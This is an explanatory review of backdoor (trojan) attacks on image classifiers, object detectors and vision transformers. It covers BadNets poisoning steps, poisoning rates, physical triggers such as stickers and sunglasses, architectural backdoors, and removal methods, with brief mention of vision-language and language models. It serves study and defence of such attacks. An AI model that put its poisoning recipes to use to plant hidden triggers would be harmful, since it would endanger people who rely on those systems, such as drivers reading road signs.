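# Pixel-pattern backdoors in image classifiers: data poisoning, transfer learning and early detection methods

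## How an image classifier can carry a backdoor

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or the common kinds of road sign. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into such a network and that appears only when the picture contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other pictures the network works as its user expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the example of a road-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. They called such a network a BadNet.

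### From pixels to a label

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the picture is in colour. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 numbers. In the longer journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues write the network as a function F_Θ that turns N input numbers into M output numbers, one for each class, where Θ is all the values that training can adjust.

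The network has layers of neurons between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function φ to produce its activation. The activations of layer i are a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i). φ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. After the last layer, a function called softmax converts that layer's scores into M positive numbers that add up to 1. Users read these as probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one.

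Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. Each neuron in these layers receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and all the neurons in one channel share a single small grid of weights, called a filter. This has the same effect as sliding the filter across the image and recording how well each spot matches it. One filter may give high activations at edges, another at bright dots. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer, then turn the detected features into class scores. The designer fixes the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, their sizes and the choice of φ, before training sets the weights and biases.

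Training needs a set of pictures x_i with correct labels z_i, and a loss function L that measures how far the network's output is from the right label. It aims to find the parameters Θ that minimize the sum of L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i) over the whole set. This problem can't be solved exactly for a large network, so the training procedure, as *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) describes, repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure doesn't check whether a label is true or whether a feature is a sensible basis for it, so the network can learn any regularity in the data that lowers the loss.

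To judge the result, the user measures accuracy on a validation set: labelled pictures held out from training.

When Gu and colleagues wrote, training a deep network from scratch could take weeks on many processors, so users often turned to transfer learning. In this method, a user downloads a network that someone has already trained for a related task (the teacher model), keeps its convolutional layers to detect shapes, and replaces and retrains only the last layers on their own pictures. The new network, the student model, inherits whatever the retained layers compute.

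### Measuring a backdoor

Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some images and usually change the labels of those images to a target label, the wrong class they want the classifier to assign to any image with the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives the standard measures, including the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of all images in the final training set. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned images to 1,000 ordinary ones, the rate is 100/1,100, or about 9%.

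Two further figures describe the finished network. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of pictures carrying the trigger that receive the label the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues exclude pictures of the target class from the attack success rate, because a network with no backdoor would also give most of them that label. With ten classes of equal size, including them would give such a network a success rate of about 10%.

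### Three positions for an attacker

How much an attacker can do depends on which part of the process they control. Gu and colleagues first considered an attacker who is hired to train the model. The user sends an architecture and a training set to a cloud service, which sends back a set of weights. A dishonest service can add poisoned images, change the training settings, or write some of the weights by hand.

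Someone who only contributes data has far less power. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered an insider on a data-collection team who does not know the model's architecture, cannot see the rest of the training set, and can add only a few labelled images. They tested face recognition with about 600,000 training images. Five poisoned images were enough when the backdoor's key was one particular picture. When the key was a pattern that could appear on many different faces, about 50 poisoned images, less than 0.01% of the training set, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

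Anyone who downloads a published pre-trained model can use it directly or build student models from it. The publisher may not be the one who originally trained it. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues) describes an attacker who downloads someone else's network, retrains part of it and republishes it. The altered network has the same structure as the original and differs only in its weights, which no one can interpret by inspection.

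### The attacker's two aims

Gu and colleagues state the problem formally for the hired trainer. The user receives parameters Θ′ and does not fully trust them, so the user measures the network's accuracy A on a private validation set D_valid and accepts it only if A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a∗. The required level a∗ might come from a service contract, from experience with the task, or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house. Let Θ∗ be the parameters that honest training would have produced and Θadv those that the attacker returns. Let P(x) be a function equal to 1 if picture x contains the trigger and 0 if not. The attacker wants two things:

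1. A(F_Θadv, D_valid) ≥ a∗, so that the user accepts the network.
2. For every x with P(x) = 1, the network F_Θadv gives a label l(x) that differs from the label F_Θ∗ would have given.

In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the label l(x), while in an untargeted attack any wrong label is enough. The word "every" describes an ideal, so researchers report how often the attack works. In transfer learning the attacker has three aims: the teacher must pass validation on its own task, the student must pass validation on the new task, and the student must misclassify images from the new task that contain the trigger.

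Validation on clean pictures cannot show whether the attacker has achieved the second aim. Accuracy is the average score over the validation pictures, where a right label scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If no picture in the set carries the trigger, then P(x) = 0 for all of them, and the second aim places no condition on how the network labels them. Two networks that agree wherever P(x) = 0 therefore get the same accuracy, however much they differ on pictures that carry the trigger.

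A bigger validation set of the same kind hardly helps to reveal a backdoor. TrojAI's *Introduction*, the opening page of the documentation for a US research programme on trojan detection, says that a good trigger must be rare so that it does not turn up in tests. Suppose a trigger occurs by accident in one ordinary picture in a million. A validation set of 10,000 pictures then has about a 1% chance of containing it, and a single wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Liu, Xie and Srivastava point out that users of neural networks tolerate occasional mistakes, so nobody would have cause to investigate.

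A user who knew the trigger could add it to some test pictures and expose the backdoor in minutes. Without that knowledge, later theoretical work showed, finding a backdoor can be computationally infeasible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave a classifier an extra component that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.

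That result does not apply to backdoors installed by poisoned labels alone. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure which installs a trigger test such as P from labelled examples is also a method for learning P. A defender with full access to the network and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the procedure and reconstruct the test. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the proof does not depend on the type of network. However, the defender needs examples that carry the trigger, and a clean validation set has none.

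### A second network inside the first

Gu and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with two hypothetical networks that receive the same image. One classifies digits normally, and the other only detects the trigger. A final merging layer passes on the digit classifier's answer unless the other network detects the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's label.

A hired trainer cannot deliver a model with a separate detector network and merging layer, because the user specified the architecture and would notice the additions. The attacker has to fit both functions into the existing layers by changing only the weights.

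A simplified example shows how a network can carry a backdoor without changing its output on ordinary pictures. Suppose the network classifies digits, and the trigger is a small cluster of bright pixels in a corner that is normally dark. A convolutional filter whose weights match the cluster gives a high activation wherever the cluster appears. The fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position, so one of their neurons can respond to that filter's output only in the corner. A large weight from this neuron to the attacker's target class then outweighs the digit's contribution to the class scores. On ordinary pictures the neuron's activation is zero, so it doesn't affect the scores.

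The attacker does not have to work out such weights by hand. When the training set includes poisoned images, the total loss combines the loss on ordinary images with the loss on poisoned ones, and gradient descent reduces both together. Gu and colleagues tested whether this works in a fixed architecture, first on handwritten digits and then on road signs.

Their assumption that a changed architecture would expose the attacker now looks too optimistic, at least where users copy model code from strangers. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted sub-network. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, had already built something close to the two-network design without retraining the target network.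 Their attack combines the output of a separate trigger-detecting network with that of the unmodified model, according to *TrojanNet*, a trade-press article from PortSwigger.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a detector for a small checkerboard into one of the network's standard layers. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 80.2% of clean pictures correctly and 10.0% of those with the checkerboard, which is chance level. After they wiped all the weights and retrained the network on pictures of faces, the checkerboard still pushed accuracy down to chance, whereas a BadNet put through the same treatment was no more sensitive to its trigger than a network that had never had a backdoor. A backdoor stored only in the weights is harder to see in the code, but wiping the weights removes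 it. In these experiments, however, the architectural backdoor could not make the network output a chosen class. It also needs a direct connection from the input to a late layer, which a careful reader of the code can look for.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

To plant a backdoor, an attacker interferes with a classifier's training and can choose the trigger freely. Adversarial examples are different: they are pictures with small, often invisible changes that make a normally trained classifier go wrong. The attacker searches for these changes after training, and they must exploit weaknesses the network already has. Gu and colleagues point out that the freedom to choose a backdoor trigger allows a less noticeable sticker than one computed to fool a road-sign classifier that has no backdoor.

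They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because a classifier has to treat some features of a picture specially. Goldwasser and colleagues strengthened this argument by showing that even if a training method guaranteed freedom from adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could return a network that no efficient test could distinguish from an honestly trained one, yet that misclassifies a slightly altered version of every input. Using their backdoor requires a secret key, unlike a natural adversarial example, which anyone may find and use.

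Older forms of data poisoning also differ in their aim, which is to make a model perform badly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance figures usually expose it. Ordinary testing can also expose some targeted attacks. Gu and colleagues discuss an experiment by Shen and colleagues on jointly trained networks, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused errors on a chosen class 99% of the time. A validation set would have revealed these errors because they occurred on ordinary inputs.

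### Origins

Data poisoning is older than deep learning. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attacker fed the filter spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and it began to block legitimate messages. Geigel (2013) brought the trojan to neural networks by training a network on a compromised dataset and encoding a malicious program in its weights. A specific input caused modified code around the network to interpret the encoded data as a payload. The image backdoors that followed need no such code and change only the label the classifier assigns.

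Several of these attacks appeared in 2017. NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack and describes the work of Chen and colleagues as concurrent. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) published their trojaning attack as a Purdue University technical report. Gu and colleagues added a small mark to an ordinary picture, while Liu, Xie and Srivastava, at the University of Maryland, used whole pictures of a kind that the user would never think to test, such as a spy's face shown to a system for admitting staff. Their trojans activated on more than 99% of such inputs.

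## Handwritten digits: a few bright pixels in the training data

Gu and colleagues first tried their attack on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Few people would gain from fooling a digit reader, but the task is small enough that the researchers could train a separate network for each version of the attack and then inspect its filters.

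The attack used a common network for this task and left its architecture unchanged. The first convolutional layer has 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and the second has 32 filters. After each of these layers, a pooling step averages every 2 by 2 block of activations. A fully connected layer of 512 neurons follows, and then an output layer with one neuron per digit. When trained on clean data, this network classified 99.5% of digits correctly.

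### Copying, stamping and relabelling

Gu and colleagues used two triggers. One was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same corner. They checked that this corner is dark in all the original images, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a random fraction p of the training images, where p is more than 0 and at most 1.
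2. Copy these images and add the trigger to the copies.
3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training set, keep the originals, and retrain the network on the enlarged set.

Keeping the originals helps the attacker because the network then trains on the same handwritten 3 twice, once labelled 3 and once, with a bright pixel added, labelled 4. The two images differ only in that pixel, so the network can fit both labels only by making its output depend on it. In some runs, the training error did not settle until Gu and colleagues changed the step size or the number of images in each training batch. An attacker could make these changes only if hired to train the network.

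The attacker adds 60,000p copies to the 60,000 original images, so the poisoning rate is 60,000p / (60,000 + 60,000p), or p/(1 + p), rather than p. Even copying every image gives a rate of only 50%. Gu and colleagues charted their results at 10%, 33% and 50%. If these are shares of the final training set, the numbers of images are as follows.

| Poisoning rate | p | Poisoned copies | Final training set |
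|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | about 6,700 | about 66,700 |
| 33% | 1/2 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

This is a reading of the paper's chart, since the paper does not list the image counts. It fits the two higher levels well, because p = 1/2 and p = 1 produce 33% and 50%. If the 10% were p itself, the attacker would have added 6,000 images and the poisoning rate would be 9.1%, which is only a small difference.

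### One digit or all ten

In the single-target attack, the attacker aims to make the network read one digit i as another digit j whenever the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network trained without poisoned data. At worst, a user testing 10,000 clean digits would see about 17 extra mistakes.

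Their error figures for triggered images count errors against the attacker's labels. If the attacker wants a 3 to become a 4, a triggered 3 that the network labels 4 counts as correct. The attack success rate is therefore 100% minus the error. The highest error in any of the 90 attacks was 0.09%, when the attacker wanted 1s to become 5s. MNIST has roughly 1,000 test images of each digit, so this is about one image.

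The all-to-all attack changes every triggered digit i to i + 1. A network can't do this just by favouring one class when it detects the pixel, because the right answer for the attacker still depends on which digit is in the image. Built from separate networks, this attack would need a second digit classifier with shifted labels as well as the trigger detector. The retrained network did the same job within the original architecture:

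| Network and images | Average error |
|---|---|
| Honest network, clean images | 0.50% |
| BadNet, clean images | 0.48% |
| BadNet, triggered images | 0.56% |

The attack therefore succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the backdoor. The triggered error was higher than in the single-target attacks, probably because the network still has to recognise the handwriting. The digit 9 had the highest error in all three rows, at 1.19%, 0.99% and 0.99%.

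### Filters for the trigger

To see how the network detected the trigger, Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of two all-to-all BadNets, one for each trigger. In both, some filters appeared to detect only the trigger. Each filter is applied at 576 positions (24 by 24), and at most 25 of them include any given pixel, so a filter devoted to one corner pixel has nothing to detect across most of the image. Training had produced something like the separate trigger detector that the attacker was not allowed to add. But the evidence is only visual, since Gu and colleagues did not test whether switching these filters off removed the backdoor.

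Raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 50% increased the error on clean images and made the backdoor slightly more reliable by reducing the error on triggered images. All the charted errors lay between about 0.5% and 1.1%. The attack already worked at 10%, the lowest rate charted, so the experiment doesn't show how little poisoned data would be enough. The minimum hardly matters to a hired trainer, but at these rates an insider would have to get thousands of visibly mislabelled digits past their colleagues.

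### Fifty-seven pairs of sunglasses

Chen and colleagues, whose attacker only contributes data, needed far fewer poisoned images. They used about 600,000 face images, taken from videos of 1,283 people, and counted a match only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, because security systems often require high confidence.

In one version, the attacker blends a pattern into the whole photograph. If x is the photograph, k the pattern and α a number between 0 and 1, the poisoned image is αk + (1 − α)x. At α = 0.2, each pixel is one fifth pattern and four fifths face. The attacker can keep α low in the training images, which someone might inspect, and raise it when using the backdoor. With a Hello Kitty cartoon at α = 0.02 in 115 training images, the attack succeeded 37% of the time when α was raised to 0.1 and 83% of the time when it was raised to 0.2. People are less likely to notice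 random noise than a cartoon, so the attacker can use a higher α. With a noise pattern at α = 0.2 in 115 training images and 0.5 in use, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

Blending changes the entire picture, which is awkward for someone standing in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also pasted images of glasses onto the faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 90%. The attack still worked when the glasses were faint in the training images (α = 0.2) and fully visible only at test time. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning, and the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor.

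The poisoning rate here is about a thousandth of the lowest rate in the MNIST chart. However, the average person in this dataset has only about 470 images, so 57 poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of the images with the target label. Chen and colleagues tested a simple filter on two of their attacks, including the faint glasses. It discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the average image but removed none of the poison.

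Other glasses worked much less well. Large black-framed reading glasses, faint in the training images, gave only 7% success with 57 images, and the medium size gave 22% with 115. With 577 images, every pair Chen and colleagues tried passed 90%. They suggest that the thin frames are harder to learn because they cover less of the face.

They also photographed five friends in real glasses from five angles, and tested each person on a network poisoned partly with photographs of the other four. With sunglasses, the attack succeeded every time for two of the five after only 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs and half digitally edited. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

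The attack also needs more images when the poison can affect only part of the network. Chen and colleagues took a face network with earlier layers already trained on clean data and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. The blended cartoon then needed 1,154 images to reach 93%.

### Size, position, colour and rate

These experiments each varied a few settings on one kind of task. *SoK* (2023) systematically compares 11,120 backdoored models across four convolutional architectures and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet). In most of the models, the trigger was a plain square whose side was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side, so even the largest covered 0.64% of the area. The poisoning rate ran from 0.5% to 2%. The experimenters replaced clean images with poisoned ones instead of adding poisoned copies, and started from pre-trained networks with most layers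 frozen, which makes the attack harder.

The size of the trigger square had the largest effect. On MNIST, attacks on AlexNet had a success rate of about 10% with squares of 4% or 6%, and up to 80% with squares of 8%. *SoK* also counts images that already belong to the target class, so a 10% success rate means the backdoor had no effect. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, increasing the square from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on a ResNet from 40% to over 90%. A higher poisoning rate increased success when the square was small, but made little difference when it was large.

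The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, squares smaller than 8% worked in the corners and mostly failed in the middle, where they overlap the object. On TinyImageNet, squares worked in the middle but generally not in the corners. *SoK* tentatively attributes this to objects in TinyImageNet not being centred.

The attacker also has to place the trigger where it appeared in the training images. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that moving it by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. This is consistent with the backdoor depending on position-specific weights in the fully connected layers.

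Colour matters mainly through contrast. A black square in the corner of an MNIST digit had little effect because the background is already black, while a white one worked. On CIFAR-10, with a trigger size of 4% and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack's success rate on GoogLeNet rose from 10% with a black square to almost 90% with a white one, although the white square was also in a different corner. Gu and colleagues used a bright mark on a background that is always dark, which is close to the best case for the attack.

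Clean accuracy fell more as the poisoning rate rose, but almost always by less than one percentage point. The exception was ResNet on TinyImageNet, which fell from 84.0% to 81.9% at 2% poison. *SoK* also tested two less visible triggers, WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. Under these conditions, both were harder to learn than the square, with attack success rates of at most 59% and 90% at 2% poison, compared with 99% for the square.

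In *TROJANZOO*, an evaluation platform from late 2020, Pang, Zhang and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the finding on size. On CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images, enlarging the trigger from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the success of most attacks by less than ten points. When they shrank it to one pixel, the BadNet attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time. However, they allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to five points, far more than the MNIST BadNets lost and enough for many users to notice.

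The difference probably lies in what the attacker controls. Pang and colleagues mainly considered someone who trains the whole model and publishes it, while the attacker in *SoK* only supplies a little data to a user who retrains few of the layers. One of their tests supports this. The BadNet attack succeeded 72.4% of the time when they mixed triggered images into every training batch in a fixed proportion, but 59.3% when they simply added the images to the dataset. Only someone who runs the training can control the mix in each batch. A single pixel is therefore enough for a dishonest trainer, but a data contributor who wants a reliable backdoor needs a bigger mark or a larger share of the data.

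Visibility mattered more than size in their experiments too. A 3 by 3 trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded 94.5% of the time when opaque and 72.4% when 80% transparent. On ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs, even a 7 by 7 trigger with the same transparency did no better than chance. Scattering the nine pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 72.4% to 97.6%.

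It remains unclear which architecture is most vulnerable. *SoK* ranks VGG as the easiest to backdoor and attributes this to its large number of weights. Pang and colleagues found VGG harder to backdoor than ResNet or DenseNet, and suggest that networks that extract features better also pass on the trigger better. In *SoK*, AlexNet's resistance depended on which layers the user retrained. The attack success rate was close to zero when all the feature layers and most of the classifier were frozen.

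### The same patches on vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, rather than sliding filters over it. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and a mechanism called attention then moves information between tokens at every layer. Many of these models predict the class from an extra summary token that collects information from the whole image.

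The old BadNet attack works on transformers. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) proposed a stealthier attack and compared it with an ordinary BadNet trigger enlarged to fill one 16 by 16 patch. The BadNet trigger succeeded between 97.8% and 99.9% of the time on four datasets, but clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 70.2% on the full ImageNet task with 1,000 classes and from 98.1% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10. A user with a strict accuracy requirement would reject such a model. Other attacks in the same comparison reduced clean accuracy little or not at all, so the loss is not inherent to backdoors in transformers.

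A transformer can also respond to a trigger in places where it never appeared in training. Liu and colleagues found that a 3 by 3 trigger in a small convolutional network worked only in its original position, and success averaged about 10% over all 900 positions. In a transformer, a trigger that replaced the central patch during training succeeded 99.3% of the time on average across all 196 patches. This transfer to new positions depends heavily on the set-up. A fainter trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only along its own row and column. In the comparison on four datasets, the BadNet patch averaged between 1% and 15% over all positions.

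Backdoor attacks are less reliable at low poisoning rates. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined ready-made models from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences. At a 1% poisoning rate, attacks on some of the transformers had success rates of only 40% to 70%. The researchers left out lower poisoning rates because those attacks generally failed.

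*BadPatches* (2025) reports an even lower figure for mixture-of-experts vision models, in which a router sends each patch to only some parts of the network. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, an ordinary square succeeded 1.6% of the time. Placing the trigger on the patches the router selects made the attack effective at such low rates. These models therefore remain vulnerable to an attacker who designs the trigger for them, even when a plain square fails.

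Similar limits appear in segmentation models, which label every pixel. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports that the plain transformers ViT-B and DeiT learned small local triggers less reliably than Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, or the convolutional ConvNeXt-T. It proposes that attention across the whole image dilutes the signal from a small patch.

For models that generate text from images, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that triggers 5 or 10 pixels wide succeed less often than 20-by-20-pixel squares, which still cover less than 0.8% of the image. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at a 1% poisoning rate all reached high success at about 5% on LLaVA-1.5. A somewhat larger patch or more poison often restores the attack.

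Karayalçin and colleagues also looked in transformers for a counterpart to the MNIST network's trigger filters, and tested whether it caused the backdoor behaviour. They ran pairs of images, identical except for the trigger, through each transformer and averaged the difference in activations at a given layer. Scaling this average to length 1 gave a direction r in activation space. They then replaced each weight matrix W that writes into that space with W − rrᵀW, which stops the layers from writing anything along r. Across 33 backdoored models with several kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method clearly failed in one case, a pattern blended over whole images from CIFAR-100.

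For fixed patches, the trigger was present in the image tokens from the earliest layers and reached the summary token only later, usually abruptly, over two or three layers. So these networks also appear to detect the patch locally before it affects the predicted class. But finding the direction requires images with and without the trigger, so a user who does not know the trigger cannot remove the backdoor this way.

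## Road signs: a sticker on a stop sign, and a backdoor that survives retraining

A backdoor in a road-sign classifier is more dangerous than one in a digit classifier, because a car may drive straight through a junction if its classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit. The attack is also harder. An MNIST digit sits in the middle of a small image, which leaves an empty corner for the trigger. A road sign can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size and from many angles, and the size and angle of a sticker on it vary too. Gu and colleagues trained backdoors into a network for US signs, then tested whether a backdoor still worked after a user had retrained the network for Swedish signs.

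### Three triggers on US signs

The network was Faster R-CNN, an object detector, which finds and classifies objects in a photograph. Five convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of features. A region-proposal network uses these features to draw boxes around places that may contain a sign. Fully connected layers then use the features inside each box to classify it as a type of sign or as "not a traffic sign".

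The training data came from a US collection of 8,612 images, with a bounding box and a label for each sign. Gu and colleagues used only three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They used the boxes to decide where to paste the trigger and how large to make it. The dataset did not include the angle of each sign, so the pasted trigger faced the camera even when the sign did not.

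Otherwise they poisoned the data as they had for the digits. They trained two BadNets for each trigger, one for each type of attack. The single-target attack labelled stop signs with the trigger as "speed limit", while the random-target attack gave any sign with the trigger a random wrong label. The single-target results, in per cent, were as follows.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
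|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Average clean accuracy hardly changed with the yellow square and the flower, and fell by 2.9 points with the bomb.

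With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%, a larger loss than the averages show. Weights of about 30% for stop signs, 23% for speed-limit signs and 47% for warning signs reproduce all four averages, so these are probably the shares of each class in the test set. With these weights, a 12-point loss on speed-limit signs lowers the average by less than three points.

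A user who checked each class separately could have noticed this. Rejecting any network that scored more than five points below an honestly trained one in any class would have ruled out the bomb network and also the yellow-square network, which lost 5.4 points on speed-limit signs, but not the flower network. An attacker can run the same check before delivery and choose the trigger that lowers these scores least. The user also needs to know roughly what an honestly trained network would score in each class, which someone who has outsourced the training may not.

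Gu and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell most on speed-limit signs. "Speed limit" was the target label in all three attacks, but this can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy on these signs also fell to 83.2% in the random-target attack with the yellow square.

In that attack, the BadNet classified only 1.3% of signs correctly when the yellow square was present. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of the same images correctly, eight points below its accuracy on clean ones, so the square itself makes signs somewhat harder to classify. The backdoor accounts for the further drop of 80.7 points. Guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so to score almost zero the BadNet must still recognise the sign and avoid the correct answer. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, a loss that a strict user might not accept.

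### From a Post-it note to other real objects

These results all came from triggers pasted into image files. To test a physical trigger, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The BadNet classified the photographed sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

That figure is the probability the network assigned to its answer for one picture, not an attack success rate. The photograph shows that real paper can trigger a backdoor trained with a digital square, but not how often it does so at other distances, at other angles or in poor light.

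Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test on face recognition. They photographed ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven ordinary objects that served as triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. A trigger appeared in 2,670 of the 3,205 photographs. They then retrained the last two layers of pretrained face networks on both clean and poisoned photographs.

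At a poisoning rate of 25%, six of the seven triggers succeeded at least 98% of the time on a VGG16 network, and the earrings succeeded 69% of the time. Wenger and colleagues summarise the success rate as over 90% for every trigger except the earrings, but white tape reached only 81% on a DenseNet. They also call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, although the dot stickers reduced clean accuracy from 99% or 100% to 90% on two of the three networks.

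Wenger and colleagues' 25% poisoning rate is thousands of times higher than the rates in Chen and colleagues' face experiments, mostly because the datasets differ in size. Wenger and colleagues had about 430 clean training photographs, so a data contributor would need only about 140 poisoned images to reach 25%. Chen and colleagues used similar numbers of poisoned images among 600,000 clean ones.

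The earrings failed because of their position. When the experimenters digitally moved them onto the face, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered its rate from 98% to 72%. Face networks rely mainly on the middle of the face and give little weight to the image edges. The best place for a physical trigger depends on which parts of the image the network already uses.

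Two further tests gave the attacker fewer resources. In the first, the attacker could supply photographs of only 10 of the 75 people, and the target label was someone outside that group. The sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the dots fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%. In the second, the attacker had no photographs of people wearing the trigger, so pasted sunglasses or a bandana onto clean pictures. These backdoors responded to the real objects about as reliably as to the pasted ones. This supports what the Post-it photograph suggested, at least for faces photographed at close range.

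### Signs seen from a moving car

The evidence for attacks on object detectors on the road is less consistent. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) filmed traffic signs from moving cars and vehicles from flying drones. They found that the usual method of pasting triggers into training images, which works on classifiers, did not attack detectors effectively in these conditions. They then developed Morphing, a method that builds photographs of physical triggers into the training scenes. In the videos on their project page, detectors poisoned this way label real stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs when the trigger is attached.

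In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on the same recordings of real signs and came to a different view of what goes wrong. A detector can put two boxes around one sign and label them differently. Earlier researchers usually counted an attack as successful if the target label appeared at all. Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often the detector still reported the true label.

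The table below gives their results on real signs with a blue square as the trigger. Each figure is a percentage of triggered signs, averaged over three trigger positions. "Plain poisoning" is BadDet, a 2022 attack that, like BadNets, changes only the training images and labels.

| Detector | Plain poisoning: target label reported | Plain poisoning: true label still reported | With penalty: target label reported | With penalty: true label still reported |
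|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 26.8 |
| FCOS | 79.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 44.4 |
| DINO | 79.8 | 22.2 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1 | 21.8 | 67.7 | 30.9 |

With plain poisoning, Faster R-CNN gave 94% of the signs the attacker's label, but it also gave 99% of them the correct label. How a car would respond to two contradictory labels depends on the rest of its software. In separate tests, FCOS and Faster R-CNN sometimes gave the same object both labels even when the attacker poisoned every eligible training image.

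This matters for the original experiment, which used the same kind of detector. Gu and colleagues report how many stop signs their network classified as speed-limit signs, but not how many of those it also detected as stop signs. The 90.3% for the yellow square may therefore include signs that the network also labeled correctly.

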